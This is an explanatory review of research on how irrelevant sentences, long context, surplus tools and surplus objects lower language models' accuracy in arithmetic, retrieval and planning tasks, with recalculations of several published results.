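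The program first creates a solution path with a chosen number of steps. It then adds distractor nodes, which may depend on quantities in the path but never feed into them. Templates turn every node into a sentence, and the program shuffles the sentences. All arithmetic is modulo 5, meaning that only the remainder after division by five counts, so 16 becomes 1. One small problem asks how many meat markets the Arts Campus has:

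| Statement | Value | Needed? |
|---|---|---|
| The Arts Campus has 3 T&T Supermarkets | 3 | Yes |
| The Engineering Campus has 4 T&T Supermarkets | 4 | No |
| The Science Park has one more Zion Market than the Arts Campus has T&T Supermarkets | 3 + 1 = 4 | Yes |
| The Arts Campus's seafood supermarkets equal the sum of its T&T Supermarkets, its meat markets and the Science Park's Zion Markets | 3 + 1 + 4 = 8, which becomes 3 | No |
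| The Arts Campus has four times as many meat markets as the Science Park has Zion Markets | 4 × 4 = 16, which becomes 1 | Yes |

The solution path runs from T&T Supermarkets to Zion Markets to meat markets. The seafood total is tempting because it uses all three quantities, but no step on the path uses it. Deleting both distractors therefore cannot change the answer, and identifying them doesn't require judging whether they sound important.

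Yang and colleagues give each solution three scores, each either pass or fail:

- *Step accuracy* requires every equation to be correct and to use only quantities that the model has already defined.
- *Path accuracy* requires all the right dependencies and no extraneous quantities, but ignores mistakes in the arithmetic.
- *Answer accuracy* requires only the correct final number.

A model that finds four Zion Markets and then writes that 4 × 4 leaves 0 fails on step accuracy and answer accuracy but passes on path accuracy. A model that works out the unneeded seafood total but still gives the correct answer, 1, passes on answer accuracy but fails on path accuracy. It should fail on step accuracy too, because Yang and colleagues describe path accuracy as looser than step accuracy. Both measures can therefore penalize a detour that leaves the answer correct as heavily as one that makes it wrong.

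One experiment tested six models on problems with two to five reasoning steps and one to fifteen distractors. The prompt included five worked examples and a list of which quantities could depend on which. At five steps, increasing the number of distractors from one to fifteen cut the step accuracy of xAI's Grok-3-Beta from 43 to 19 percent and that of GPT-4.1 from 26 to 2 percent. Both lost 24 points, which was 56 percent of Grok's initial accuracy and 92 percent of GPT-4.1's. Even with only 100 problems per condition, drops this large are very unlikely to be due to chance.

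The low scores with a single distractor need another explanation, and the unusual arithmetic is probably part of it. In one example, GPT-4o-mini chose all the right quantities but calculated 3 − 4 as 0, when the answer modulo 5 is 4. The test has no filler condition like Qu and Gomes's, so some of the further decline may come from the longer text.

Answer accuracy held up better. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the strict solution format, which the models learn from the examples. Guessing may also help, since there are only five possible answers. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, studied iGSM, the earlier benchmark from which GSM-DC takes its vocabulary and sentence templates. iGSM uses arithmetic modulo 23, so a random guess is right about 4 percent of the time. Always answering zero is right about 15 percent of the time, because any product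 with a zero factor is zero.

Puduppully and colleagues also trained small models from scratch and tested them on problems longer than those in training. On the longest problems, 31.6 percent of the correct answers came with invalid written solutions. A model that leaves out unneeded quantities has not necessarily worked out which ones matter, either. Models trained on solutions with unnecessary steps wrote such steps too, and when the researchers changed only the question at the end of a problem, some models still calculated quantities needed only for the original question. The path score thus measures what a model writes, which may partly reflect the examples it has seen.

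### Whether errors follow a power law

Yang and colleagues write that the error rate grows roughly in proportion to m^δ, where m is the number of distractors and δ depends on the number of reasoning steps. For Grok, they give δ as about 0.11 at two steps and 0.49 at five, and conclude that distractors do more harm in problems that need more reasoning steps.

If E is the share of solutions that fail on step accuracy, Grok's E at five steps rose from 57 to 81 percent as the number of distractors, m, rose from 1 to 15. This gives an exponent of ln(81/57) / ln 15, or 0.13. An exponent of 0.49 would have raised E from 57 to 215 percent, which is impossible. Even if Grok had failed every problem with fifteen distractors, the exponent would have been only 0.21. GPT-4.1 started at 74 percent, so its exponent can't exceed 0.11, yet Yang and colleagues describe its slope as similar to Grok's.

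The researchers do not define the error rate any further, and it could have other meanings. A rise in wrong final answers from 10 to 38 percent would give an exponent of 0.49. Counting only the errors beyond those the model makes without distractors would give the same exponent if the model failed about 48 percent of problems without them. However, the prompting tests began with one distractor, and the researchers point to the step accuracy curves when they introduce the power law. If the power law is based on those curves, the published exponent is wrong.

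The exponent is also a poor way to compare depths, because it can fall as the number of steps grows even when distractors do equal harm at every step. If Grok had the same chance of getting each step right, independently of the others, its scores at five steps would correspond to 84 percent accuracy per step with one distractor and 72 percent with fifteen. At two steps, the same rates would produce 71 and 51 percent of solutions without an error, and the exponent would be 0.19, compared with 0.13 at five steps. Over ten steps, only 18 and 4 percent of solutions would be free of errors, even though the chance of an error at each step would be unchanged.

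### Newer models

Both the leading models and GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, lost almost nothing on the audited NoOp clauses. The blog post concludes that Apple's findings no longer describe the leading models, but the choice of clauses explains those models' results at least as well as progress between models does.

Comparing models on the same distractors gives better evidence of progress. In Apple's original test, o1-preview lost 15 points and GPT-4o lost 32, which suggests that longer reasoning helps. *†DAGGER* (Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Kar, 2026) reports a similar pattern on 3,685 problems in Bangla. The distractors were quantities of the same object belonging to someone else, other measurements of the object in question, and events that someone cancelled or reversed. GPT-4.1 and a native speaker checked that the distractors did not change the answers. Standard models with 3 to 12 billion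 parameters lost up to 41 points, while Qwen 3 models trained to reason at length lost 14 to 20.

On one of the two source collections, the larger Qwen 3 model's accuracy fell from 88.0 to 70.5 percent, while the extra reasoning lengthened its average output from about 2,100 tokens to 3,700. Distractors about someone else's objects were the most harmful across the models, with error rates between 46 and 94 percent.

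These are small models, and the leading models of 2026 probably do much better. A single clearly irrelevant clause had little effect on Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5. The GSM-DC results come from models released no later than early 2025, so they are weak evidence of how current models would perform with fifteen distractors.

### People and surplus numbers

Irrelevant facts distract people too, but it is hard to say whether people are more or less distractible than these models. The dilution effect, described by Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley in 1981, is only a loose parallel, because in that effect irrelevant information makes people's judgments less extreme. A model that reads that some kiwis are small subtracts them from the total and gives an exact wrong answer.

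Pupils who use every number in a word problem resemble the models more closely. Shi and colleagues cite studies from 1979 to 2002 in which irrelevant information lowered the accuracy of some children and adults. Textbook exercises may encourage pupils to use every number, since they usually contain only the numbers needed. The Apple researchers suspect that the models' training problems had the same feature, so pupils and models may have learned the same habit. Yang and colleagues mention the flanker task, in which people respond to a target letter more slowly and less accurately when distracting letters surround it.

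None of this includes a human score to compare with GPT-4o's 63 percent. The Apple researchers wrote that the scores of a schoolchild who understood mathematics would not vary as much as the models' did when only names changed, but they did not test any children. Giving pupils the NoOp questions would help settle the dispute about wording. If most of them also subtracted the small kiwis, the kiwi question would be a poor test of whether a model reasons.

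### From sums to plans

Solving a GSM-DC problem resembles working backward from a goal, which is one part of planning. The number of meat markets depends on the number of Zion Markets, which depends on the number of T&T Supermarkets. Similarly, the parcel robot can put the parcel down in C only if the robot is in C, which requires an open door from a room it can reach. A model that loses track of such dependencies in a GSM-DC problem may well do so when planning.

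But each quantity in GSM-DC has only one definition, so the solution path is fixed in advance. A planner has to choose between paths, and it may need to explore several before knowing which facts matter. Extra objects can also add possible actions. If the robot can pick up any of the thirty chairs and lamps, it has thirty more first moves to reject.

Mistakes also have different consequences in arithmetic and planning, so a drop in arithmetic accuracy cannot predict how many plans will fail. A model that wrongly subtracts five kiwis gets the problem wrong and receives no sign of the error. A robot that needlessly picks up a lamp can put it down and still deliver the parcel, unless it has also gone through a door that locks behind it.

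## Length, competing statements and attention

In Qu and Gomes's test, adding a sentence of filler without numbers lowered each model's score by at most one percentage point. An agent's context, however, can contain tens of thousands of tokens that have nothing to do with its next action. These could do harm simply by making the text longer, or only when they compete with the fact the model needs. Mentioning thirty chairs and lamps would hinder the parcel robot if length is the problem, but would have little effect if competition is, in which case the danger is another sentence about a door.

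Testing this requires two kinds of added text. *Neutral filler* does not resemble the needed evidence and contains no alternative answer. A *competing statement* has the same form as the evidence. If the evidence is "The door from A to C is locked", then "The door from D to E is open" is a competing statement. "The door from A to C is open" is a competing statement that also conflicts with the evidence, because it gives a different state for the same door.

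### Position, padding and "context rot"

Early studies usually changed length and content together. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave models a question with 10, 20 or 30 passages from Wikipedia, only one of which contained the answer. The models did best when that passage came at the beginning or end and worst when it was in the middle. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 88.3 percent of the questions correctly when it received only the right passage, and 56.1 percent with no passages. With 20 or 30 passages and the answer in the worst position, it did worse than with no passages. The other passages were those a search program had ranked most relevant to the question, so each one added both length and competing content.

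*Same Task, More Tokens* (Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg, 2024) used true-or-false questions that required two facts, such as who is younger than whom. Padding the text to 3,000 tokens lowered the average accuracy of five models from 92 to 68 percent, where guessing would give 50. Accuracy fell even when the padding only repeated the two paragraphs needed for the answer, and so added no competing statements. In most models, padding with passages from books also lowered accuracy more than padding with paragraphs that resembled the evidence but described other people, which would have done more harm if competition were the only cause.

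A commenter on the forum Hacker News coined the name *context rot* and attributed the problem to contexts with "lots of distractions and dead ends". Researchers often credit the name to *Context Rot* (2025), a report from Chroma, a company that works on retrieval for AI applications, but Willison (2025) had quoted the comment a month earlier.

Chroma tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. In one test, the model had to find the best writing advice the author had received from a college classmate, which was to write every week. A single distractor, such as advice from a college professor, lowered performance, four lowered it further, and the harm grew with the length of the text. Performance also fell with length even without distractors. All 18 models did better when the researchers shuffled the sentences of the surrounding text. The position of the answer made no notable difference,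 unlike in the 2023 study.

Chroma also tested models on 306 questions about past conversations. Every model did better with about 300 tokens of relevant excerpts than with the full history of about 113,000 tokens. Some of the full histories contained misleading passages, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of length from the effect of competing statements. Chroma does not offer a mechanism for the decline.

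### Hiding the filler from the model

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to remove competing statements altogether. They split each problem into evidence and a question and put filler between them. The problems were sums of three variables from a list of 50, GSM8K questions, short programming tasks, and multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU.

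They also checked whether the models could still find the evidence by asking them to copy it and the question word for word. Llama 3.1 8B copied 970 of 1,000 exam questions perfectly from texts of 30,000 tokens, yet its accuracy on the exam was 24.2 percent lower than with short texts. However, the copying took place in separate calls, so it doesn't guarantee that the model also found the evidence while solving the problem.

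The first version used essays as filler, which could distract the model, and the second used blank spaces, which should distract it less. In the third, an attention mask gave every filler token a weight of zero, so the model could not read the filler. The hidden tokens still counted toward the position numbers, so the evidence stayed as far from the question as before. The table shows accuracy in percent without filler and the change in percentage points with 30,000 masked tokens.

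| Task | Llama 3.1 8B | Change | Mistral 7B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of variables | 97.0 | −50.0 | 66.0 | −34.0 |
| GSM8K | 86.1 | −19.6 | 64.5 | −15.1 |
| Exam questions | 62.8 | −21.1 | 53.8 | −11.8 |
| Programming | 57.3 | −50.0 | 34.8 | −7.9 |

Du and colleagues concluded that input length itself reduces accuracy, because masked tokens contain nothing that could distract a model. When they put 30,000 spaces first and the evidence directly before the question, accuracy still fell by up to 20 percent for Llama and 17 percent for Mistral, so the distance between the evidence and the question does not seem to be the whole explanation.

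The larger commercial models mostly lost less accuracy. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o lost nothing on the sums, one point on the exam questions and seven on GSM8K, while Gemini 2.0 gained six points on GSM8K. But Claude fell from 82.2 to 14.6 percent on the exam questions. That is below the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options, so many of its outputs were probably refusals or answers in the wrong format. The published figures for Claude's sums are identical to those for its programming tasks, which suggests a copying error.

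Du and colleagues also tried a remedy in which the model recites the relevant evidence, then solves the problem in a new prompt that contains only the recited text. On GSM8K with 26,250 tokens of essays as filler, this raised Mistral's accuracy from 35.5 to 66.7 percent. It also raised accuracy from 70.6 to 76.2 percent without filler, so part of the gain comes from restating the problem. The method only works if the model can find the evidence.

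### The share of attention left for the evidence

The case for competition starts from how the model turns its match scores into attention weights. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each token's score and divides by the total. If the evidence has score E and the other tokens have scores s₁ to sₙ, the share of attention left for the evidence is

```
share = exp(E) / (exp(E) + exp(s₁) + ... + exp(sₙ))
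```

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(E) gives

```
share = 1 / (1 + exp(s₁ − E) + ... + exp(sₙ − E))
```

So only the gaps between the scores matter. Suppose the evidence scores 5 and each of 1,000 filler tokens scores −3. The gap is 8, so each filler token adds exp(−8), or 0.00034, to the denominator. Together they add 0.34, and the evidence keeps a share of 0.75. Now add two near-copies of the evidence that score 4.5. Each adds exp(−0.5), or 0.61, and the share falls to 0.39. About 3,600 more filler tokens would have the same effect.

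Length still matters under this formula. With 32,000 filler tokens at the same score of −3, the evidence's share of attention would be only 0.09. For the evidence to keep at least half of the attention, the gap between its score and the filler's must be at least the natural logarithm of the number of filler tokens, which is 6.9 for a thousand tokens and 10.4 for 32,000. The effect of long filler thus depends on how low the model scores it, which only an experiment can determine.

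### Neutral filler against competing statements

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, ran such an experiment on five open models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Each text contains one sentence of evidence at a random position, such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and ends with a question about that code. Liu compared four conditions with the same evidence and question. All except the short version also had the same total length.

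The table shows the results for Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the model Liu tested in most detail. The last column gives the median probability of the right code at 32,000 tokens as a percentage of its value in the short text, with random numbers as the filler in the neutral and masked conditions.

| Condition | Text around the evidence | Accuracy | Probability kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | None | Baseline | 100% |
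| Neutral | Random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence | 0.96 to 1.00 at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens | 99.6% |
| Competing | Other sentences about secret codes | 0.11 to 0.21 at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens | 0.9% |
| Masked | The neutral filler, hidden from attention | 0.48 to 0.54 at 32,000 tokens | 30% |

Neutral filler had almost no effect on accuracy, even when it made up nearly all of a 32,000-token text. The same was true for three of the other models at the lengths Liu tested, which were at most 4,000 tokens. The exception was OLMo 2 1B, whose accuracy was 0.91 with neutral filler at about 2,000 tokens.

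The masked condition bears directly on Du and colleagues' argument. Masking random-number filler lowered accuracy by 46 points at 32,000 tokens, although the same filler did not lower accuracy when the model could read it. The evidence was equally far from the question both times, so the mask itself must have caused the drop. Liu suggests that masking leaves a long gap in the position numbers of the visible tokens, a gap that doesn't occur in training. That explanation is untested, and masking did much less harm to the smallest model. Still, the comparison shows that the drop in accuracy with masked filler doesn't simply measure the effect of length.

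### Competition or contradiction

Most of the drop to between 0.11 and 0.21 comes from contradictions, so it isn't strong evidence that similar text distracts models. Liu drew the nouns in the competing sentences at random from a list of 51, so some of those sentences gave a conflicting code for the river. At 32,000 tokens, the average text contained about 50 of these conflicting sentences, and every text of 4,096 tokens or more had at least one.

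Some of the texts of up to 2,048 tokens contained no conflicting sentence, so Liu could separate the effect of conflict from that of length. Across the five models, accuracy was between 0.97 and 1.00 without a conflicting sentence and between 0.25 and 0.52 with at least one. In a separate test, Liu inserted up to five sentences about other nouns, and their number explained at most 0.3 percent of the variation in loss. At these lengths, sentences in the same form did almost no harm unless they were about the same item. This experiment doesn't show whether that is also true in longer texts, because all of those contained conflicting sentences.

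By the rule used earlier, a conflicting sentence is not irrelevant. Nothing in the text marks 4821 as the true code and the others as false, so with one rival code, even a perfect reader could only guess and would be right half the time. With 50 rivals, it would give the code Liu counts as correct about one time in fifty. Low accuracy on these texts therefore doesn't indicate a weakness in the model, because the description is misspecified and better attention could not fix that.

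Liu also measured the share of attention that went to the evidence, averaged over the eight heads that attended to it most in the short text. Across 126,473 trials, the logarithm of this share explained 35 to 58 percent of the variation in loss within each model, while the logarithm of text length explained 2 to 8 percent. For Qwen 2.5 1.5B, there was hardly any loss until the share had fallen to about 0.35, which is about half its usual level, and then the loss rose steeply.

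This is a good prediction, but Liu did not test whether changing the attention changed the answers. A model that is about to output a rival's code has to attend to the rival to copy it, so low attention to the evidence could be part of choosing the wrong code rather than its cause. In texts without a contradiction, where there was little loss to explain, attention accounted for only 2 to 10 percent of the variation.

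### When the model has to reason

Looking up a code requires little more than copying, whereas most of Du and colleagues' tasks also required calculation or judgment. Liu's own results on exam questions are less favourable to the view that length does little harm. Without filler, Qwen 2.5 1.5B answered 59.1 percent of the questions correctly. At 4,096 tokens, it answered 57.5 percent correctly with neutral filler, 53.9 percent with masked filler and 36.0 percent with spaces. Spaces thus lowered accuracy by 23 points, although they contain no competing answer. They caused no such drop at 2,048 tokens.

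Liu acknowledges that some forms of length do hurt reasoning. One possible reason is that thousands of consecutive spaces are unlike ordinary text, so they may be less neutral than they seem. Liu also repeated Du and colleagues' masking test on exam questions with two models, of 3 and 7 billion parameters, and their scores fell by 11 to 18 points at 30,000 masked tokens. Liu did not test readable filler at that length, so some of this loss may still be due to length.

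Larger models that reason before answering are also affected. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports tests on IMOAnswerBench, a set of olympiad mathematics problems, with and without surrounding text.

The added text in *Reasoning Shift* lowered accuracy by 9 percent for gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2 Thinking, 12 percent for Qwen3.5-27B and 15 percent for Gemini 3 Flash Preview. The models also produced far fewer reasoning tokens for the same problems, in some cases 74 percent fewer on average. The shorter reasoning could explain the lower accuracy, but the experiment does not establish this.

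*You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on seven collections of tasks with long inputs. For both models, searching the input with file commands worked about as well as receiving all of it at once, or better. The gains reached 40 points, but some documents were longer than the 200,000 tokens that Opus 4.5 can handle in one call, so the largest gains may have little to do with distraction.

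In the parcel robot example, these results suggest that a long list of furniture would rarely stop a model from finding the sentence about the lock. The list could still make the model worse at working out a route, particularly if it causes the model to reason for less time.

### How an unrelated sentence weakens the right answer

Even a few unrelated words can change a model's output. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, traced this effect in five open models of up to 8 billion parameters. Their main example is the unfinished sentence "The capital of Germany is", which should continue with "Berlin". They measured the *logit* of the right answer, which is the raw score a model gives a possible next token before converting the scores into probabilities.

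| Text added before the question | Change in the logit of "Berlin" |
|---|---|
| "Germany's capital city is Berlin." | +4.8 |
| "The capital of France is Paris." | +1.8 |
| "Calculator." | −0.2 |
| "Computers are useful." | −1.1 |
| "Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently." | −2.3 |
| "The capital of Germany is Munich." | −2.6 |

A drop of 1.1 in the logit for "Berlin" would cut its odds to a third if the other logits stayed the same. The longer sentence about computers did almost as much harm as the false statement about Munich. The sentence about France has the same form as the evidence but concerns another country, and it helped, probably because it shows what kind of answer should follow. This fits Liu's finding that sentences about other nouns did little harm. The effect of unrelated text levelled off at a length of about 50 tokens.

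Kukreja and colleagues then followed the information through the layers:

1. Parts of each layer called MLPs process every token separately and add associated information to it. They did this for "Germany" and also for "Computers". The information added to "Germany" stayed practically the same when the unrelated sentence was present, so the model had not lost what it knew about the country.
2. Some attention heads, which the researchers call parroting heads, copied words from the unrelated sentence to the last position in the text, where the model predicts the next token.
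3. Other heads in the middle layers looked for words that could answer the question. They gave 19 to 27 percent of their attention to a correct answer stated in the right form, but only about 1 percent to unrelated text. This selection worked, yet "Berlin" still lost support.
4. The researchers replaced the outputs of all the middle-layer heads at the last position with outputs from a run without the added text. In four of the five models, this restored between 41 and 90 percent of the lost logit. It also removed 45 to 87 percent of the benefit of a helpful sentence in those models, so it would be a poor remedy.

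### Intrusion heads

To find a narrower target, Kukreja and colleagues scored every head by multiplying its attention to the unrelated text by the drop in its direct support for the right answer. They call the highest-scoring heads *intrusion heads*, most of which are in the later layers.

Without added text, these heads attend to the question and to a marker at the start of the text. When an unrelated sentence precedes the question, some of that attention moves to the sentence. The heads then promote words such as "Computers" and support "Berlin" less. Almost all of the lost support comes from smaller contributions by the rest of the text, mainly the question, and the unrelated words do not directly suppress "Berlin". This resembles the attention-share formula, in which added tokens reduce the weight left for everything else.

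Compared with neutral filler of the same length, the text about computers still increased support for distracting words, but much of the difference in support for the right answer disappeared. Part of the drop in support for "Berlin" therefore comes from having extra text before the question, even when that text is not about computers.

At the last position, the proposed remedy blocks about ten intrusion heads, or 1 percent of all heads, from attending to the added context. Each head's attention weights must add up to one, so its weights on the remaining text increase. If a head gave 40 percent of its attention to the context, its other weights grow by a factor of 1/0.6, or 1.67. Kukreja and colleagues chose the heads using simple factual questions and excluded those that help a model find useful evidence.

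They then tested the same heads on harder tasks, using four models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. The tasks were GSM-IC, GSM-DC, questions that require two Wikipedia passages (HotpotQA) and questions about medical abstracts (PubMedQA). On average, the mask restored 57 percent of the accuracy the models lost to distractors. When the mask covered twenty heads, including some that also retrieve useful evidence, it restored only about 30 percent.

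Recovery varied widely around the average. With eight extra paragraphs, Llama's accuracy on the Wikipedia questions fell from 68 to 18 percent, and the mask raised it to 47 percent. With four extra paragraphs, accuracy fell to 44 percent and the mask made no difference. For the medical questions, the main table gives a recovery of 63.3 percent but the appendix gives 45.3 percent, which would lower the overall average to about 52 percent.

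In a separate experiment, the researchers replaced the model's entire internal vector at the last position with the vector from a run without distractors. This restored 97.6 percent of the lost accuracy on average. They call it an *oracle* replacement because it needs the undistracted run, which an ordinary user would not have. In three of the four models, they made the replacement at layer 30 of 32, where the prediction of the next token is nearly complete. Inserting a nearly finished answer from the undistracted run should restore most of the accuracy wherever the damage began, so the result provides little evidence about the damage's origin.

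### What the interventions establish

The scores that identify intrusion heads are correlations, but some later experiments changed the model directly. Kukreja and colleagues put a paragraph of unrelated text before factual questions, then restored the original outputs of twenty intrusion heads. This recovered between 22 and 74 percent of the lost logit, while restoring the same number of other heads recovered at most 14 percent. This is good evidence that part of the harm comes through intrusion heads. The accuracy gains from masking also show that these heads affect performance on harder tasks.

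Masking may not work for the reason the researchers give. On the factual questions, unrelated text lowered Llama's logit for the right answer by 1.5 to 1.9 on average, and a ten-head mask raised it by only about 0.01. An effect that small can't easily explain the 29-point gain on the Wikipedia questions. The mask may help there mainly by redirecting attention from a long context to the question.

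The mask also does not identify which part of the context is irrelevant. When a text contained both a helpful and an unrelated sentence, blocking the intrusion heads from all of it made the right answer less likely in three of the five models. The researchers could avoid this by blocking the heads from only the unrelated sentence, but only because they knew where it was. A program that could pick out the sentences about lamps and chairs in the parcel robot's description could delete them instead of masking them.

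## Surplus tools and objects in planning tasks

Surplus tools and objects can distract a model, and they also give it more possible plans to choose from. By contrast, an unrelated sentence about computers can weaken a model's support for "Berlin" as the capital of Germany, but it doesn't make "computers" a plausible answer. With three possible actions at each of four steps, the parcel robot can choose from 81 sequences. If it can also pick up any of the thirty chairs and lamps at each step, it can choose from almost 1.2 million.

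Conventional planning programs search through possible sequences of actions, so surplus objects can overwhelm them. In *LENS* (2026), a language model removed irrelevant objects from a scene before a planning program planned how a robot should move certain objects to a marked area. This made little difference in light clutter but raised the success rate in heavy clutter. A language model doesn't list every sequence, so the number of sequences is a poor guide to how hard it will find the task. But it does have to pass over every surplus option each time it chooses an action.

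### Similar tools that cannot do the job

Sun and colleagues tested the effect of surplus tools in the Agent Planning Benchmark, which also covers broken tools and unsolvable tasks. Its problems come from five public collections and from real use of an online agent platform. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made many of them longer, and the whole plans average about twelve steps. The surplus-tool test uses 150 problems that ask for a whole plan and 150 that ask for the next action. Each has five versions, with 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 extra tools, which gives 750 cases of each kind. The lengthened problems already had about nine tools on average, so adding ten roughly doubled the list.

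A language model wrote the extra tools, under instructions that each one fit the scenario and naming style of the real tools but be impossible to use for the user's goal. For someone booking a flight, it might write a tool that shows the seat map. In one stock analysis problem, the added tool fetches the company's logo.

Gemini 3 Pro graded the answers using a reference solution. It marked a plan correct only if the plan was logically sound, could be carried out and met all the user's requirements. Its grades matched human grades on 92 percent of the 720 answers that people also graded. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with the original tools and with extra ones, averaged over the five versions.

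| Model | Whole plan, original tools | Whole plan, extra tools | Uses of extra tools in 750 plans | Next step, original tools | Next step, extra tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77.3 | 55.4 | 115 | 85.3 | 78.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3 | 67.0 | 50 | 86.7 | 85.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.2 | 69.9 | 46 | 80.0 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.3 | 54.7 | 60 | 80.0 | 78.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.3 | 40.2 | 27 | 78.0 | 79.3 |
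| GPT-4o | 26.7 | 21.4 | 77 | 73.3 | 69.6 |
| InternVL3.5-241B | 22.3 | 23.4 | 80 | 77.3 | 74.0 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 24.0 | 25.2 | 98 | 67.3 | 65.3 |
| InternVL3.5-30B | 12.0 | 8.9 | 78 | 60.0 | 57.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 30.7 | 29.7 | 73 | 74.0 | 75.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 32.7 | 31.2 | 108 | 72.0 | 72.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 16.0 | 12.7 | 97 | 64.0 | 67.7 |

With surplus tools, GPT-5 lost 22 points when writing whole plans, Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 12 and Gemini 3 Pro lost 7. When choosing the next action, GPT-5 lost 6.7 points, Claude lost about one and Gemini 3 Pro gained 2.9. Each score with the original tools comes from about 150 problems, so a change of one or two points is only a few problems, and the small gains are no evidence that surplus tools help.

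The whole-plan scores of the six InternVL and Qwen models changed by at most 3.3 points, but this doesn't mean the models are robust. Qwen3-VL-32B used surplus tools almost as often as GPT-5, but most of its plans were wrong anyway, and a surplus call doesn't lower the score of a plan that has already failed. InternVL3.5-30B lost three points, which was a quarter of its successes. All twelve models date from 2025 or earlier, so the strongest models of late 2026 may do better.

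### How a small error rate adds up

Sun and colleagues attribute the difference between the two modes to how a model writes a whole plan. It must choose every tool before seeing any results, so the chance of a wrong choice grows with each step, and one wrong choice can ruin the steps that depend on it.

Suppose a model has a 2 percent chance of choosing a surplus tool at each step. A single-step test will catch this error 2 percent of the time, but a twelve-step plan will contain at least one surplus call with probability 1 − 0.98¹², or 21.5 percent. This calculation doesn't assume that an early mistake ruins later steps. The benchmark fails the whole plan for a single surplus call, even if it is the last one.

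The published counts support the first half of the explanation. The twelve models used surplus tools 145 times in 9,000 next-step answers, a rate of 1.6 percent. At that rate, about 18 percent of twelve-step plans would include a surplus tool. The models used surplus tools 909 times in 9,000 whole plans, so at most about 10 percent of those plans included one. Accumulation over many steps is therefore more than enough to explain why surplus tools appear more often in whole plans, and planning ahead doesn't seem to make a wrong choice more likely at any given step.

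For the same reason, the small losses on next-step problems don't show that a step-wise agent would finish more tasks. Each of those problems starts from a correct history and ends after one choice. A real step-wise agent would make about twelve choices in a row and could make a surplus call at each one. It could also read the tool's useless output and try something else, but the surplus-tool test ends before this can happen.

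Calls to surplus tools also can't account for all the lost plans. GPT-5's 115 calls could have spoiled at most 115 of its 750 plans, which is 15 of the 22 percentage points it lost. Such calls explain at most 7 of the 12 points Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost, and at most 4 of the 13 Gemini 2.5 Flash lost. The rest of the loss must come from plans that used only the original tools. The longer list may have led the models to choose badly among those tools or to leave out steps. Chance may also have contributed, because each comparison depends on how well the model happened to do on the original problems.

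### When a surplus call is a mistake

The judge's instructions may also have caused some of the loss. For whole plans, they listed the extra tools, called them a trap and required the judge to mark any use of them as an error. For next steps, they described such use as "severe tool misuse". The judge therefore could not assess whether a particular call did any harm.

In one published example, a model clearly chose the wrong tool. It needed a paper's earliest citation count, but the tool is described as returning growth trends rather than specific counts. In another example, the error is more doubtful. GPT-5 planned a study of clownfish as an invasive species and correctly began by querying a government database of sightings, but it also included a call to a tool that looks up the classification of marine species. The judge graded the plan zero, which the scoring guide reserves for plans with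 no logical merit, and its only stated reason was that the tool was on the list. The lookup adds a call but probably leaves the rest of the plan intact.

The judge is more tolerant of unexpected solutions in the rest of the benchmark, but the rule about surplus tools overrides this tolerance. Of the plans that people graded, 54 were correct but different from the reference, and the judge agreed with people on 50 of them.

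The counts limit how much this rule can lower scores. If every surplus call had been harmless and every plan containing one had otherwise been correct, the rule would have lowered GPT-5's score by between six and seven points, Claude's by between five and six, and Gemini 3 Pro's by only about one. However, warning the judge about a trap could have made it stricter about the rest of the plan. Grading the same plans again without the warning would test this.

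Sun and colleagues also ran a test in which some of the added tools were useful. They took 106 problems that five leading models had all solved, gave every tool a price, and added cheap tools that combine several steps, along with overpriced or redundant ones. The judge accepted any valid plan. The models produced correct plans for 82.5 to 91.2 percent of the problems. Some decline was likely even without new tools, because the researchers had selected only problems that every model had already solved. The extra tools therefore seem to have done limited harm when the models were allowed to use them.

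### Objects that play no part

Robots often receive a description of their surroundings as a *scene graph*, a list of objects with their properties and the relations between them. In an early test, *EmbodiedRAG* (Booker, Byrd and colleagues, 2024) gave language models 40 household tasks in simulated kitchens, such as cooking an egg or putting lettuce in the bin, and added either 290 or 1,135 nonexistent objects to the scene graphs. The planners used GPT-4o-mini or Llama 3.1 70B.

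One planner received the full list of objects at every step, while another received only a selection. To make the selection, a language model first named the things the task would probably need, such as an egg, a pan and a source of heat, without any information about the kitchen. A program then picked the objects on the list whose names were closest in meaning to these. The strictest version of this planner, which could never request the full list, did no worse with 1,135 surplus objects than with 290 in success rate, speed or text used. All the other planners did worse with the larger number. Overall, selecting objects improved speed and text use more than it improved the success rate.

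This test is hard to interpret as a test of distraction for two reasons. First, with GPT-4o-mini and 1,135 surplus objects, an average of 15 of the 40 tasks ended because the input exceeded the model's limit. Second, the surplus objects were invented, so the model was also given false information. If a task requires a spoon and the list includes one that isn't there, even a perfect planner might go looking for it.

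In a separate test, Booker and colleagues removed the invented objects but listed 28 properties for each real one, such as its temperature and whether it could break. A GPT-4o-mini planner given all of this information completed 6.6 percent of its tasks. The strict selection raised this to 13.3 percent, and also searching for objects mentioned in the planner's written reasoning raised it to 15 percent. The search helped when the need for an object emerged partway through a task, such as a tool to flip an egg that was already cooking.

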